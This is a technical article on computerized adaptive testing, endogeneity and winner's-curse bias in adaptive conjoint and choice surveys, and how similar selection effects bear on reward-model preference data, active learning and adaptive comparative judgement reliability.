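The middle item carries the most information, so the test asks it, and the examinee answers correctly. The new estimate is the most probable ability given that answer. To find it, multiply the normal curve, which is proportional to $e^{-\theta^2/2}$, by the probability of a right answer, $\sigma(\theta)$, and look for the peak. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives

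$$1 - \sigma(\theta) = \theta$$

The left side is how strongly the right answer pushes the estimate up, and the right side is how strongly the population average pulls it back towards 0. The two sides are equal at $\theta = 0.40$, the value in the earlier example.

Only the items at −1 and 1.5 remain, though a large bank would have one with a difficulty near 0.40. The harder item was the least informative of the three at the start but is now the more informative of the two. If the examinee gets it right, the estimate rises to 0.92. If not, it falls only to 0.23, because a wrong answer was already 75% likely.

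### Scoring and stopping

The estimate in this example is Bayesian, so the population average pulls it towards 0. The alternative is maximum likelihood, which uses only the answers. If an examinee gets three of four items of difficulty 0 right, maximum likelihood gives an ability of 1.10, the level at which someone would get 75% of such items right, while the Bayesian estimate is 0.51. After 30 right answers out of 40, the estimates are much closer, at 1.10 and 0.97.

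The pull toward the starting assumption is useful during the test because it keeps the estimate finite after a run of right answers. It is harder to defend in a reported score, because two students with identical answers could get different scores if the starting assumption depended on their grade. Wise and Kingsbury therefore recommend maximum likelihood for the final score in nearly all circumstances. Han and Huh describe programmes that use a Bayesian estimate for the early items and switch to maximum likelihood by the end.

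The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of items, which gives everyone a similar workload. A test can also stop once the standard error is small enough, so that all scores are about equally precise. This makes the test longer for people whose ability is poorly matched by the items in the bank. For example, if the hardest items have a difficulty of 1.5, an examinee with an ability of 3 would need about 68 Rasch items to reach a standard error of 0.3, compared with about 40 if every item matched their ability.

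Licensing exams often need only a pass or fail decision. They can stop as soon as the examinee is clearly above or below the pass mark, so examinees closest to the mark answer the most questions. Han and Huh point out that when only the decision matters, a fixed test of items aimed at the pass mark can be more efficient than an adaptive one.

### Why programmes do not simply maximize information

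When items differ in discrimination as well as difficulty, the maximum-information rule favours the most discriminating ones. Han and Huh simulated 2,000 examinees who each answered 20 items from a bank of 400. Choosing by maximum information gave the smallest standard errors, but it never used more than half of the bank and used the most discriminating items constantly. That wastes expensive items and makes the most used ones easy to leak. Han and Huh report that, for this reason, real testing programmes rarely use the rule.

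There is also a statistical objection, which is that a sharp item is informative only over a narrow range of abilities, and the examinee's ability is not yet known early in the test. An item with a discrimination of 2 yields 1.0 units of information if its difficulty equals the examinee's ability, against 0.25 for an item with a discrimination of 1. If difficulty and ability differ by 2 units, the sharp item yields 0.07 and the ordinary one 0.10. One solution is a-stratification, named after the usual symbol for discrimination, which divides the bank by discrimination and saves the sharpest items for the end, when the ability estimate is more reliable. Other rules average an item's information over the range of abilities still plausible. Many programmes match difficulty to the ability estimate and ignore discrimination. In Han and Huh's simulation, both a-stratification and difficulty matching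 used the bank evenly.

Content is another constraint. If algebra items were the most informative, a maths test with items chosen only for information could include little else, and different students could be tested on different subjects. Suppose the plan calls for 30% arithmetic, 40% algebra and 30% geometry. A common method, constrained CAT, compares the test so far with the plan and takes the next item from the area that is furthest behind. After two arithmetic items, one algebra item and two geometry items, algebra is at 20% instead of 40%, so the next item is the most suitable one in algebra. This method makes the order of subjects predictable. A variant avoids this by allowing items from any area that has not yet reached its limit.

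Because these methods pick one item at a time, they can make a test's other requirements hard to meet later, for example if 60% of the items must be word problems and few suitable ones remain. The shadow-test approach avoids this by assembling a complete test before every question. The software looks for the most informative full-length test that meets all the requirements and includes the items already asked, then asks one of the new items in that test. This takes much more computing power, and Han and Huh warn that when the software cannot find a valid test, it is often hard to work out which requirement caused the failure.

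### Adapting in blocks

Many programmes have moved to a simpler compromise, the multistage test. Everyone begins with the same kind of block, perhaps 20 items of mixed difficulty, and their score determines whether the next block is easier or harder. Test developers can assemble the blocks in advance, check their content and have experts read them, which they cannot do for thousands of tests that a computer assembles during the exam. Examinees can also go back and change answers within a block, because the test adapts only between blocks.

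Adapting in blocks rather than item by item can lose little precision because the information curve is flat near its peak. If a second stage has one block of items at difficulty −1 and another at 1, an examinee with an ability of 0 is at the worst point between them, but each Rasch item still yields 0.197 units of information instead of 0.25. The loss is greater for people at the extremes, and Han and Huh still consider item-by-item adaptation the best choice when a test has to be precise over a wide range of abilities.

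Zhuang and colleagues count the SAT, the GRE and the GMAT as adaptive tests, but the three adapt at different points. The GRE, a test for graduate school admission, used to adapt after every question, and examinees could only move forward. Beat the GMAT's *The Revised GRE for B-School Aspirants, Part II* (2010) said that from 2011 examinees would be able to move around within a section and change their answers. The GRE now adapts between sections, so doing well in the first maths or verbal reasoning section leads to a harder second one. The digital SAT works the same way, with two modules in each subject, and the TOEFL English test adopted multistage reading and listening sections in January 2026.

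The GMAT still adapts after every question, a design GMAC (2024) calls "Question Adaptive". The exam has 64 questions, and candidates can change up to three answers in each section, according to GMAC's *Exam Structure, Content & Features*. The NCLEX-RN, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, also adapts after every question.

### Questions with no right answer

Personality and attitude tests can use the same loop, but the Rasch model may not suit them. It is what psychologists call a dominance model, in which a higher trait always makes a "yes" more likely. That works for the statement "I am always on time", but not for "I am sometimes on time", which both very punctual and very unpunctual people will disagree with. An ideal-point model instead gives each statement a position on the trait and makes agreement most likely for people at that position. Andrich's coffee drinkers also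 fit this pattern, since they choose the cup nearer to their own ideal.

One widely used version is the generalized graded unfolding model. Let $d$ be the distance between the person and the statement. If the only possible answers are "agree" and "disagree", we can write the odds of agreement as

$$\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{disagree})} = e^{\alpha w}\,\frac{\cosh(\alpha d/2)}{\cosh(3\alpha d/2)}$$

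The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, has the same value for $d$ and $-d$, so only the size of the distance matters. The discrimination $\alpha$ controls how quickly agreement falls with distance, and $w$ is roughly the distance at which the probability of agreeing is 50%. For example, a US military test measures tolerance with a statement about having close friends from diverse backgrounds. The statement's position is 1.39, with $\alpha = 0.87$ and $w = 3.23$. A person at 1.39 would agree 94% of the time, an average person 86%, and a person two standard deviations below average 48%.

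Choosing the next statement now works differently. The formula $p(1-p)$ is a special case of a more general one,

$$I(\theta) = \frac{[P'(\theta)]^2}{P(\theta)\,[1 - P(\theta)]}$$

where $P'$ is the slope of the response curve. In the Rasch model the slope equals $p(1-p)$, so the fraction simplifies to $p(1-p)$. An ideal-point curve is flat at its top, so its slope there is zero, and a statement placed exactly at the person's position yields no information at all. The most informative statements lie some distance away on either side.

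A single answer is also ambiguous. McMillan, in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Ideal Point Personality Assessment*, points out that when someone strongly disagrees with a moderate statement, the answer shows that the person is not in the middle of the scale, but doesn't show which side they are on. If the starting assumption is a normal curve centred on the middle, the estimate stays there, and the test may choose another statement from the region the answer has just ruled out. McMillan's solution was to begin with two or three statements from different parts of the scale and adapt only after the person had answered all of them.

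McMillan used 1,724 people's answers to 111 statements about conscientiousness to simulate adaptive and fixed tests of 6 or 12 statements. The adaptive tests estimated the trait more accurately than fixed tests of the same length, and the opening set of statements mattered more than any other design feature. But the adaptive tests were no better at identifying who falls below a cut-off score, which employers care about.

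### Choosing between two statements

Job applicants have reason to agree with every flattering statement. A forced-choice test makes that harder by offering two statements that sound about equally good and asking which is "more like me". The US military's Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) does this adaptively, and more than two million applicants had taken it by 2023. It is probably the closest that adaptive testing has come to measuring preferences on a large scale. *Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) Pre-Implementation Documentation* (Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

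Older forced-choice tests gave a point to the trait behind each chosen statement. Every point for one trait was then a point lost by another, so the scores could show that a recruit was more orderly than curious, but not that one recruit was more orderly than another. TAPAS avoids this by using a model of how people choose. It assumes that a person considers each statement separately and, if both or neither seem to fit, keeps reconsidering until exactly one does. If $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the probabilities of agreeing with each statement on its own, the chance of choosing $s$ is

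$$P(s \text{ over } t) = \frac{P_s(1-P_t)}{P_s(1-P_t) + (1-P_s)P_t} = \frac{o_s}{o_s + o_t}, \qquad o = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $(1-P_s)(1-P_t)$ gives the second form. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, where a statement's strength is the odds that this particular person would agree with it. The strength therefore depends on who is choosing, whereas a standard reward model gives an output the same score for every annotator.

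In one real pair, respondents choose between a statement about achievement and one about working in a team. With the published parameters, a person average on both traits would choose the achievement statement 40% of the time. A person one standard deviation higher on achievement would choose it 82% of the time.

A recent version of TAPAS measures 17 traits with 170 such pairs, plus six that check whether the applicant is paying attention. Each trait has a pool of 40 to 50 statements, which the developers calibrated on people who had been asked to answer honestly. For each question, the software does the following:

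1. Take the next combination of traits from a plan, such as order and curiosity. A few pairs use two statements about the same trait, which helps with scoring.
2. List the possible pairs of statements, leaving out any that differ too much in how desirable they sound or that contain a recently used statement. The desirability ratings come from people who had been asked to make a good impression.
3. Calculate each remaining pair's information at the applicant's current estimated traits.
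4. Choose at random among the pairs with at least 70% of the maximum information.
5. Update the estimates, using a Bayesian method with a normal curve for each trait.

The matching in step 2 resembles utility balance but has a different purpose. ACA matches options that the respondent should find about equally attractive, while TAPAS matches statements that would look about equally good to an employer. The applicant may still find that one statement describes them much better than another.

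TAPAS scores predict soldiers' behaviour modestly. Drasgow and colleagues report correlations of 0.24 and 0.28 between combinations of the scores and two broad measures of performance, and of 0.13 with staying in the Army for three years. Even a weak predictor can be useful when many people apply. Among recruits with low scores on the military's aptitude test, 18% of those in the bottom tenth on TAPAS left within six months, compared with 11% of the rest. The Army began using TAPAS to screen out some applicants in 2009. It had suspended both of its screens by 2017, the first because it needed more recruits. The U.S. Army (2020) described a pilot covering fiscal years 2020 to 2022.

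The evidence on reliability is less encouraging. When 310 people took an adaptive version twice, about ten days apart, the correlations between their two scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.72 for single traits and from 0.72 to 0.74 for the combinations that the Army uses. For 562 other people who took a fixed version twice, the correlations were higher, at 0.69 to 0.83 for single traits and 0.75 to 0.78 for the combinations. This is not a fair test of adaptation, because the adaptive version measured more traits with fewer statements each, and its respondents were much younger. Drasgow and colleagues also suggest that adaptation itself may lower the correlations. If a trait such as respect for rules is a mixture of several traits, a person who sees different statements the second time is taking a slightly different test.

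The best controlled comparison is by Lin, Brown and Williams, in *Multidimensional Forced-Choice CAT with Dominance Items*. They randomly assigned visitors to a website for practising job assessments to adaptive or fixed tests, each with 120 pairs of adjectives, and analysed the results of 1,150 people. The fixed tests used the pairs that were most informative for an average person. Both kinds of test used a dominance model, unlike TAPAS. The adaptive tests were only slightly more precise, and at shorter lengths they had no notable advantage. Earlier simulations found that adaptation could halve the length of a forced-choice test, but they usually compared adaptive tests with randomly chosen pairs, a much weaker baseline.

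The small item bank also limited the benefit of adaptation. Each test used 240 of the 279 adjectives, so by the end the software had few left to choose from. Requiring a closer match in desirability reduced precision slightly further. Adaptation helped more for people whose personalities were far from average, whom the fixed test suited least.

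## Bias that arises when earlier answers choose later questions

Hauser and Toubia found that adapting the questions in ACA causes some endogeneity bias. Errors in earlier answers help determine the later questions, so the final part-worths can be wrong on average even though each answer is right on average. A small gain in precision may therefore not justify adapting.

### A two-feature example

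Hauser and Toubia start with a product that has only two optional features. Suppose a buyer's true part-worths are 30 for a handle and 20 for a mesh pocket. The first question compares a bag with the handle to a bag with the pocket, and the buyer should rate the handle 10 points higher. The buyer makes a 15-point error in either direction with equal probability, then answers every later question without error.

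If the error is +15, the buyer rates the handle 25 points higher than the pocket. The pocket now seems less valuable, so a bag with only the pocket seems close in value to a plain bag, and utility balance makes that comparison the second question. The buyer answers 20, so the handle's estimate is 20 + 25 = 45. If the error is −15, the buyer rates the pocket 5 points higher than the handle. The second question is then about the handle, and the buyer answers 30, so the pocket's estimate is 30 + 5 = 35.

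| First answer | Second question | Estimate for the handle (true value 30) | Estimate for the pocket (true value 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Pocket | 45 | 20 |
| −5 | Handle | 30 | 35 |
| Average | | 37.5 | 27.5 |

Both estimates are 7.5 points too high on average, which is 25% for the handle and 37.5% for the pocket. A fixed questionnaire would not have this problem. If the second question were always about the pocket, the handle's estimate would be 45 or 15, which averages 30. The error in the first answer always ends up in the estimate for the feature that the second question leaves out. The adaptive rule leaves out the feature that looks more valuable, which in this example is always the one the error made look better.

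Errors cause bias only if they are large enough to reverse the apparent order of the two features. An error of 5 points would cause none here, because the handle would look more valuable either way. Hauser and Toubia's proof implies that both features gain the same number of points, so the less valuable one always gains more in proportion. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, as in their simulations, each feature in this pair would gain 7 points, but two features 60 points apart would gain only 0.1 each.

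### The winner's curse

The general cause is the winner's curse, a term from auctions. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the highest bidder has usually overestimated how much oil there is, and so tends to pay too much.

ACA asks about the pair with the smallest predicted difference in utility. Suppose two pairs of bags both have a true difference of 10, but the current part-worths predict 4 for one pair and 16 for the other. ACA asks about the first pair, and the answer is 10 on average, 6 more than predicted. ACA chose this pair because its predicted difference was too low. With about 1,470 possible pairs, as in one of Hauser and Toubia's simulations, at least one pair will nearly always have a predicted difference much smaller than its true difference.

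Each such surprise leads the software to correct the part-worths, and the corrections tend to be upward. If the side the software expects to win has more features, an answer larger than expected raises more part-worths than it lowers. The opposite happens when that side has fewer features, but the upward corrections were stronger in the simulations. Small part-worths are biased most because a balanced pair that differs on three features usually has two small ones on one side and a large one on the other. Since most of the three are small, the small ones tend to move in the same direction as the total. Hauser and Toubia could prove the bias only for two features, and relied on simulation for realistic products.

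In the main example, 1,000 simulated buyers with identical tastes each rated 20 pairs of laptop bags. The ten features had true part-worths of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The average estimates were 18% too high for the two smallest part-worths and 11% to 13% too high for the others, so the feature worth 10 was estimated at 11.8 and the feature worth 100 at 111.6. Most of this error inflates every estimate by the same proportion, which does not affect comparisons between features. After rescaling to correct for that, the estimates for the two smallest were still 5.6% too high, and none of the others was off by more than 1.4%.

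That can still lead to a bad decision, because one of the two smallest was price. Analysts convert part-worths to dollars by dividing by the part-worth for price, so an inflated price effect makes everything else look less valuable. The most valuable feature was worth 150 dollars to these buyers, but its estimated value was 142 dollars. A company that could add it for 145 dollars would wrongly leave it out.

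Hauser and Toubia ran several tests to isolate the cause. They let the software choose at random among the questions that met ACA's other requirements, which reduced the average bias from 4.2 points to 0.1. Allowing only pairs with equal numbers of features on both sides also removed the bias, as the explanation predicts. The most convincing test kept the questions that ACA had chosen but gave the simulated buyers new random errors when they answered. The bias disappeared, which showed that it came from the connection between the questions and the particular errors that had led to them, not from the questions alone. Asking more questions did not reduce the bias, at least in a survey of normal length. It grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off.

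Utility balance also makes rated pairs less informative. If every pair were perfectly balanced, the correct answer would always be zero, even for a buyer whose part-worths were all twice as large, so the answers could not show how large the part-worths are. ACA's pairs are not perfectly balanced, but in the simulation they were still 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design.

The evidence from real people is weaker. In the laptop-bag field experiment, the average part-worths of the 80 respondents who answered ACA's pairs were 42% larger than those of the 88 who answered fixed ones. ACA's estimates put the value of a handle to the average respondent at about 28 dollars, compared with about 16 from the fixed questions, so a company considering a 20-dollar handle would have reached opposite conclusions from the two. These differences are much larger than the simulated ones, but the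 two groups were small and contained different people. Smaller part-worths did seem to be more inflated, but the correlation was only −0.23 and far from significant. Respondents may also have exaggerated small differences to use the whole rating scale, as Green, Krieger and Agarwal suggested in 1991.

Hauser and Toubia report a bias of 12% to 18% in simulations, a little less than the random error in a typical answer, and do not consider it disastrous. Polyhedral questions with the same rating format had a bias of at most 1%, so a researcher who wants adaptive ratings can mostly avoid the larger bias.

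### When respondents differ

A second bias arises even when every buyer answers without error. Suppose half the buyers value the handle at 40 and the pocket at 20, and the other half value them the other way round, so that each feature is worth 30 on average. After the first question, the software asks each buyer about the feature they value less, so each buyer's second answer is 20. An analyst who puts all the answers into a single regression will conclude that each feature is worth 20.

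Hauser and Toubia call this selection bias. It affects population averages, while the winner's curse affects the estimates for each person. In this example, estimating each buyer's part-worths separately would give exactly the right result, because the first answer shows that the other feature is worth 20 more.

To separate the two, Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 buyers with varied tastes and kept the questions ACA had chosen for them. They then replaced the buyers' errors, their tastes, or both with new random draws.

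| New random draws | Average bias in separate estimates for each buyer | Average bias in a single regression for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 points | −41% |
| Errors | −0.5 points | −42% |
| Tastes | 6.9 points | 2% |
| Both | 0.1 points | 1% |

New errors remove only the winner's curse, and new tastes remove only the selection bias. The two biases also work in opposite directions. The winner's curse makes small part-worths too large, whereas selection made the smallest one 50% too low and the largest 7% too high after rescaling.

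Counting on the two to cancel out would be risky. If people disagree about colour but all want a handle, selection will distort the estimate for colour much more than the one for the handle. Hierarchical Bayes did not solve the problem in these simulations, because it pulls each person's estimates towards a population average that was itself too low.

### Ratings and choices

These results all come from ratings, but preference labels are usually choices. Hauser and Toubia found no significant relative bias in adaptive choice questions. They simulated 200 respondents who each made 16 choices among four products, using either adaptive polyhedral questions or fixed orthogonal ones. They sorted the true part-worths into twelve groups by size and compared the two methods' errors in each group. The adaptive questions were also 3% more efficient.

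Balance is also easier to justify for choices than for ratings. Hauser and Toubia prove that the best choice questions become more balanced as respondents become more accurate.

The test covers only one algorithm and 200 simulated people, so it could have missed a small bias. A system that searches directly for the most evenly matched pair might also behave differently. But there is no good reason to expect the 12% to 18% bias from ACA's ratings to appear in pairwise labels.

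### The reply from the likelihood principle

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argued that an analyst who has already collected the data can ignore the bias. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data can reveal about the part-worths is in the likelihood function. This function gives the probability of the observed data for each possible set of part-worths $w$. In an adaptive interview it is a product with two factors for every question:

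$$P(\text{data} \mid w) = \prod_t Q(x_t \mid \text{earlier questions and answers}) \; P(y_t \mid x_t, w)$$

Here $x_t$ is question number $t$, $y_t$ is the answer, and $Q$ is the probability that the software chooses this question. $Q$ does not contain $w$, because the software uses only the recorded answers, not the true part-worths. When an analyst compares two possible values of $w$, every $Q$ cancels, leaving the likelihood for a fixed questionnaire with the same questions. A Bayesian analysis multiplies this likelihood by a prior, so it also gives the same result as it would for a fixed questionnaire.

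This can be right even though the estimates in the two-feature example are too high. If a buyer answers 25 and then 20, the pocket is certainly worth 20 to them. The handle is worth 30 if the first error was +15 and 60 if it was −15, and both values explain the answers equally well. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common, 45 is the right average for people who give these answers. If three-quarters of them value the handle at 30, a Bayesian estimate would be 37.5.

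Hauser and Toubia average over the errors that a buyer with given tastes might make. This shows how a method performs over many repetitions for that buyer, which matters to someone choosing between methods. Liu and colleagues instead take the answers as given and average over the buyers who might have given them. Their calculation shows what to believe about a particular buyer after the interview, but it is only as good as the prior and the model.

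The bias can also disappear when an analyst combines many people's answers. Suppose that many buyers value the handle at 30 and the pocket at 20. Half of their first answers are 25 and half are −5, for an average of 10, and their second answers are all exact. A single regression on all of the answers gives 30 and 20, but averaging the buyers' separate estimates gives 37.5 and 27.5, no matter how many buyers take part. The single regression is consistent here, meaning that its estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. It fails when tastes differ, as in the example where both features seemed to be worth 20, because it assumes that everyone has the same tastes. The analyst needs a model that allows for both errors and differences in taste.

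### When the design can be ignored

Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, tested such a model on choices. They identify two conditions for consistent estimates: the initial questions must not depend on the respondent's preferences, and the analysis must include all the answers that influenced later questions.

In their simulation, 10,000 people chose monthly travel plans, which could include public transport, bike sharing and a number of taxi trips. Each person saw 16 menus of three plans and could decline all three. The first two menus were random. After that, the software estimated each person's tastes and offered the three plans, out of ten, that it expected the person to like best. The table shows two of the estimated averages, in units of 100 dollars a month.

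| Last menu used | Public transport, all menus | Public transport, first two menus left out | Having any plan, all menus | Having any plan, first two menus left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.91 | −0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.33 | −0.49 | −0.19 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.04 | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.51 | −0.42 |
| True value | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Dropping the first two menus and using only the third nearly doubles the estimated value of public transport. People who like public transport chose it in the first two menus, which were random, so the software offered them more of it. The third menu is therefore evidence of what a person likes, but without the earlier choices the model treats it as random. In the formula, $Q$ no longer cancels because the probability of seeing that menu depends on the person's tastes. The error shrinks as the later menus supply more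 of the missing history, but one of the two estimates is still noticeably off after 14 of them.

The same mistake is easy to make in less obvious ways. Danaf and colleagues warn that if a travel survey alternates between urban and suburban trips and adapts to all the answers, an analyst cannot fit a separate model to each kind of trip. Each model would be missing answers that shaped its questions.

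They also suggest that Hauser and Toubia found a bias because their estimation left out ACA's opening ratings. The main simulation, with 1,000 buyers, did leave them out, which probably explains some of the trouble with hierarchical Bayes. But the omission is not the whole explanation, because the two-feature example uses every answer and is still biased, and the simulations that isolated the winner's curse seem to have included the opening ratings. Danaf and colleagues' result is about consistency, so separate estimates from 20 answers each can be biased without contradicting it.

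### Do reward models meet these conditions?

Developers can meet the first condition by drawing the first batch of pairs at random. They also have an advantage over ACA if they use the pooled labels to choose each pair and assign it to a random annotator. An annotator's tastes then don't affect which pairs that annotator sees, so the selection bias from varied tastes should not arise in the form that Hauser and Toubia found.

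The second condition is harder to meet, because developers often discard some of the labelled pairs before training. How much this matters depends on what the filter uses to select pairs. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) describes a filter that compares the two outputs' length-adjusted probabilities under a reference language model and keeps only pairs where the gap is large enough, whichever output the annotator preferred. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, this filter would waste data without biasing the scores, because the labels on the remaining pairs would still be typical of those pairs.

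Filters that depend on the labels are more dangerous. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer output A to output B, and a developer collects three labels for each pair and keeps only the unanimous ones. All three annotators choose A 34.3% of the time and B 2.7% of the time, so A wins 93% of the remaining comparisons. The gap between the reward model's scores for A and B is then three times as large as it should be. The same happens for every pair, so the order of the outputs doesn't change, but the reward model will be far too confident.

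Other selection rules are less extreme. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for software tool use, sorts pairs into ten bins by preference strength, then samples as evenly as possible across the bins and data sources, taking the most complex tasks first. This changes the mix of strong and weak preferences but does not necessarily exaggerate them.

The bigger problem is that both conditions assume the model is correct. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that one derivation of the Bradley-Terry form requires the difference between two outputs' scores to follow a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. Annotators would have to be as consistent about two poems as about two sums whenever the gap in quality was the same. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) drops the assumption that the model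 is correct and examines what reward function training recovers from a given set of comparisons.

When the model is wrong, the choice of pairs can determine the result. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three outputs the same score. With labels on only the first two pairs, it ranks A first and C last, and predicts that 69% of annotators prefer A to C, when in fact 60% prefer C. More labels on the same two pairs will not correct this. A rule that selects the pair with the most even predicted split would also avoid comparing A with C, because the model wrongly predicts that this pair has the most lopsided split of the three. The likelihood principle does not prevent this error, because the likelihood comes from the wrong model.

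Real reward models similarly learn surface cues that predict the preferred response in their training data but have little to do with its quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a way to reduce this by giving each training pair its own weight and retraining on the same labels. With a correct model and plenty of data, this reweighting would make almost no difference.

### Reweighting the chosen examples

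In active learning, a machine-learning model helps choose which examples from an unlabelled pool a developer pays to have labelled. If the selection rule favours hard examples, the average loss (the penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions) will be higher on the labelled examples than on the whole pool, and training will minimize the first average instead of the second. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, checked 15 highly cited papers on active learning with images and found that only two mentioned this bias and neither corrected it. David MacKay had noted the bias in 1992 but dismissed it on the basis of the likelihood principle. Farquhar and colleagues object that his argument holds only if the model is correct.

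Their solution is to give less weight to examples that the rule was likely to choose. If the rule chose example number $m$ with probability $q_m$ from those still unlabelled, its weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

Suppose a developer will label 10 examples from a pool of 100. If the choice is purely random, every example gets a weight of 1. If the selection rule was five times as likely as chance to pick the first example, that example gets a weight of 0.27. If it was half as likely as chance, the weight is 1.91. For any fixed model, the weighted average loss on the labeled examples is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the whole pool.

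This works only if every unlabelled example has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the top-ranked example fails this condition, but a developer can fix that by choosing at random a small share of the time. In the example with three outputs, the pair A and C would then come up occasionally and get a large weight. With enough labels, the three scores would become equal, as they would if annotators had labelled every pair equally often. The model still could not represent the cycle, but its scores would no longer depend on the selection rule.

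Whether the weights improve training depends on the model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights helped considerably with linear regression. For a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognize handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss but made the network's predictions slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss looks too low. Active selection makes the loss look too high, and the two errors partly cancel.

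Reward models are also flexible networks, so correcting the bias during training might not help them. But these experiments used small image networks and sometimes only a few dozen labels, and a large language model trained on many thousands of pairs could behave differently. Preference data can also be weighted for other reasons. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the data for a specialized reward model because preference labels are noisy, come from many sources and are often generated by language models. These weights are meant to improve the model at a particular task, and don't necessarily make the chosen pairs representative of the pool.

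The case for correction is much stronger in evaluation. A developer who tests a finished model does not train on the test labels, so the selection bias has no overfitting to cancel. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights in evaluation because they take almost no computation and usually help.

Weighting cannot correct for pairs that had no chance of selection. Suppose a filter removes the closest 30% of pairs from a test set, and the reward model gives each output in those pairs a 50% chance of being preferred. Its average loss on them is 0.69, so the weighted estimate for the whole pool will be too low by 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21. To detect this error, the developer needs labels on some pairs drawn at random before filtering.

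## Why adaptive designs can overstate their own reliability

A biased estimate can still be useful if its users know roughly how far off it might be. With adaptive designs they often don't, because the usual measure of precision comes from the same fitted model that helped choose the questions. The best-documented case is adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ). It closely resembles preference labelling, in that many judges make pairwise choices and a Bradley-Terry model turns those choices into scores.

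### From rounds of judging to a reliability of 0.97

Adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) came out of a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, on assessing design and technology students by digital portfolios. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the main trial, in which 28 judges, mostly teachers, compared 357 portfolios. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

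The software worked in rounds, each ending once every portfolio had been in at least one new comparison. The first round used random pairs. The next three paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After four rounds, the software estimated a score for each portfolio and began choosing pairs about 0.67 logits apart (the logit is the unit of the Bradley-Terry scale). At that distance, the odds are about two to one that the higher-scoring portfolio wins, so the judges found the choices manageable and each comparison lost little information. Alastair Pollitt, who devised the method, expected it to save as much work as adaptive tests, for which researchers had claimed savings of 50% or more. Judging stopped after 17 rounds with a reported reliability of 0.95, which is very high for a school exam.

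Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported an even higher reliability, 0.97, in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*. They had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays on river flooding, using a version of the software with three Swiss rounds. The judges made 3,519 comparisons, 2.2% of those possible. When two people had marked a similar question in the usual way, their marks correlated at only 0.59.

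The statistic behind these claims is scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of variance in the scores that reflects true differences:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here $SD$ is the standard deviation of the estimated scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. In the geography study the standard deviation was 4.96 and the typical standard error was 0.81, so SSR was (24.6 − 0.66) / 24.6, or 0.97.

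SSR therefore depends heavily on how far apart the scores are. With the same standard error and a standard deviation of 2, SSR would have been 0.84. The spread in the geography study is hard to believe. The best essay scored 10.5 and the worst −12.7, which implies odds of about ten billion to one that a judge would prefer the best. An essay one standard deviation above another would win 99% of the time. The scores also correlated at only 0.63 with the essays' original marks. Whitehouse and Pollitt thought this might be peculiar to geography or caused by a complicated mark scheme.

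### How coin flips produce a ranking

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 even with random data, which contain no true differences to measure.

For example, suppose four essays, A, B, C and D, are equally good, and a coin flip decides every comparison. A is compared with B three times, and C with D three times. Three flips can't end in a tie, so each pair has a winner. If A and C both win 2 to 1, the narrowest possible margin, the Bradley-Terry model puts each winner 0.69 logits above the loser.

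An adaptive rule would now pair A with C and B with D, because the scores within each pair are equal. Suppose each pair is compared twelve times and the coin flips split evenly. A has now won 8 of its 15 comparisons, but its estimated lead over B is still 0.69. C's estimated score is also high, so A's six wins against C seem to confirm that A is strong.

Suppose instead that A had been compared four more times with each of the other three essays, again with even results. It would have the same 8 wins out of 15, but its estimated lead over B would be only 0.18. Further comparisons would shrink that lead towards its true value of zero. Under the adaptive rule, an even split between A and C would leave the lead at 0.69 however many times they were compared.

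Repeating the exercise would not average the error away, because every opening match has a winner and the rule always then separates the winners from the losers. With more essays, this happens again among the winners, and an essay that was lucky twice gets credit for beating others that were lucky once. This stretches the scale, and the standard errors in SSR do not correct for it because the usual calculation treats the pairs as fixed in advance.

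This problem is related to the endogeneity bias in conjoint interviews. Hamilton and Tawn explain that an adaptive schedule makes extreme sets of results more likely, even though the schedule does not change the estimates from a given set. They compare this to an experiment that stops after a set number of successes. Someone who flips a fair coin until it first lands heads, then divides the number of heads by the number of flips, will get 69% on average, compared with 50% if the number of flips is fixed in advance.

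### The test with real essays

Pollitt objected in 2015 that the simulations did not represent real judging. More simulations could not easily settle this, because the amount of inflation depends on how much real essays differ, and the earlier ACJ studies' estimates of that spread were themselves in dispute.

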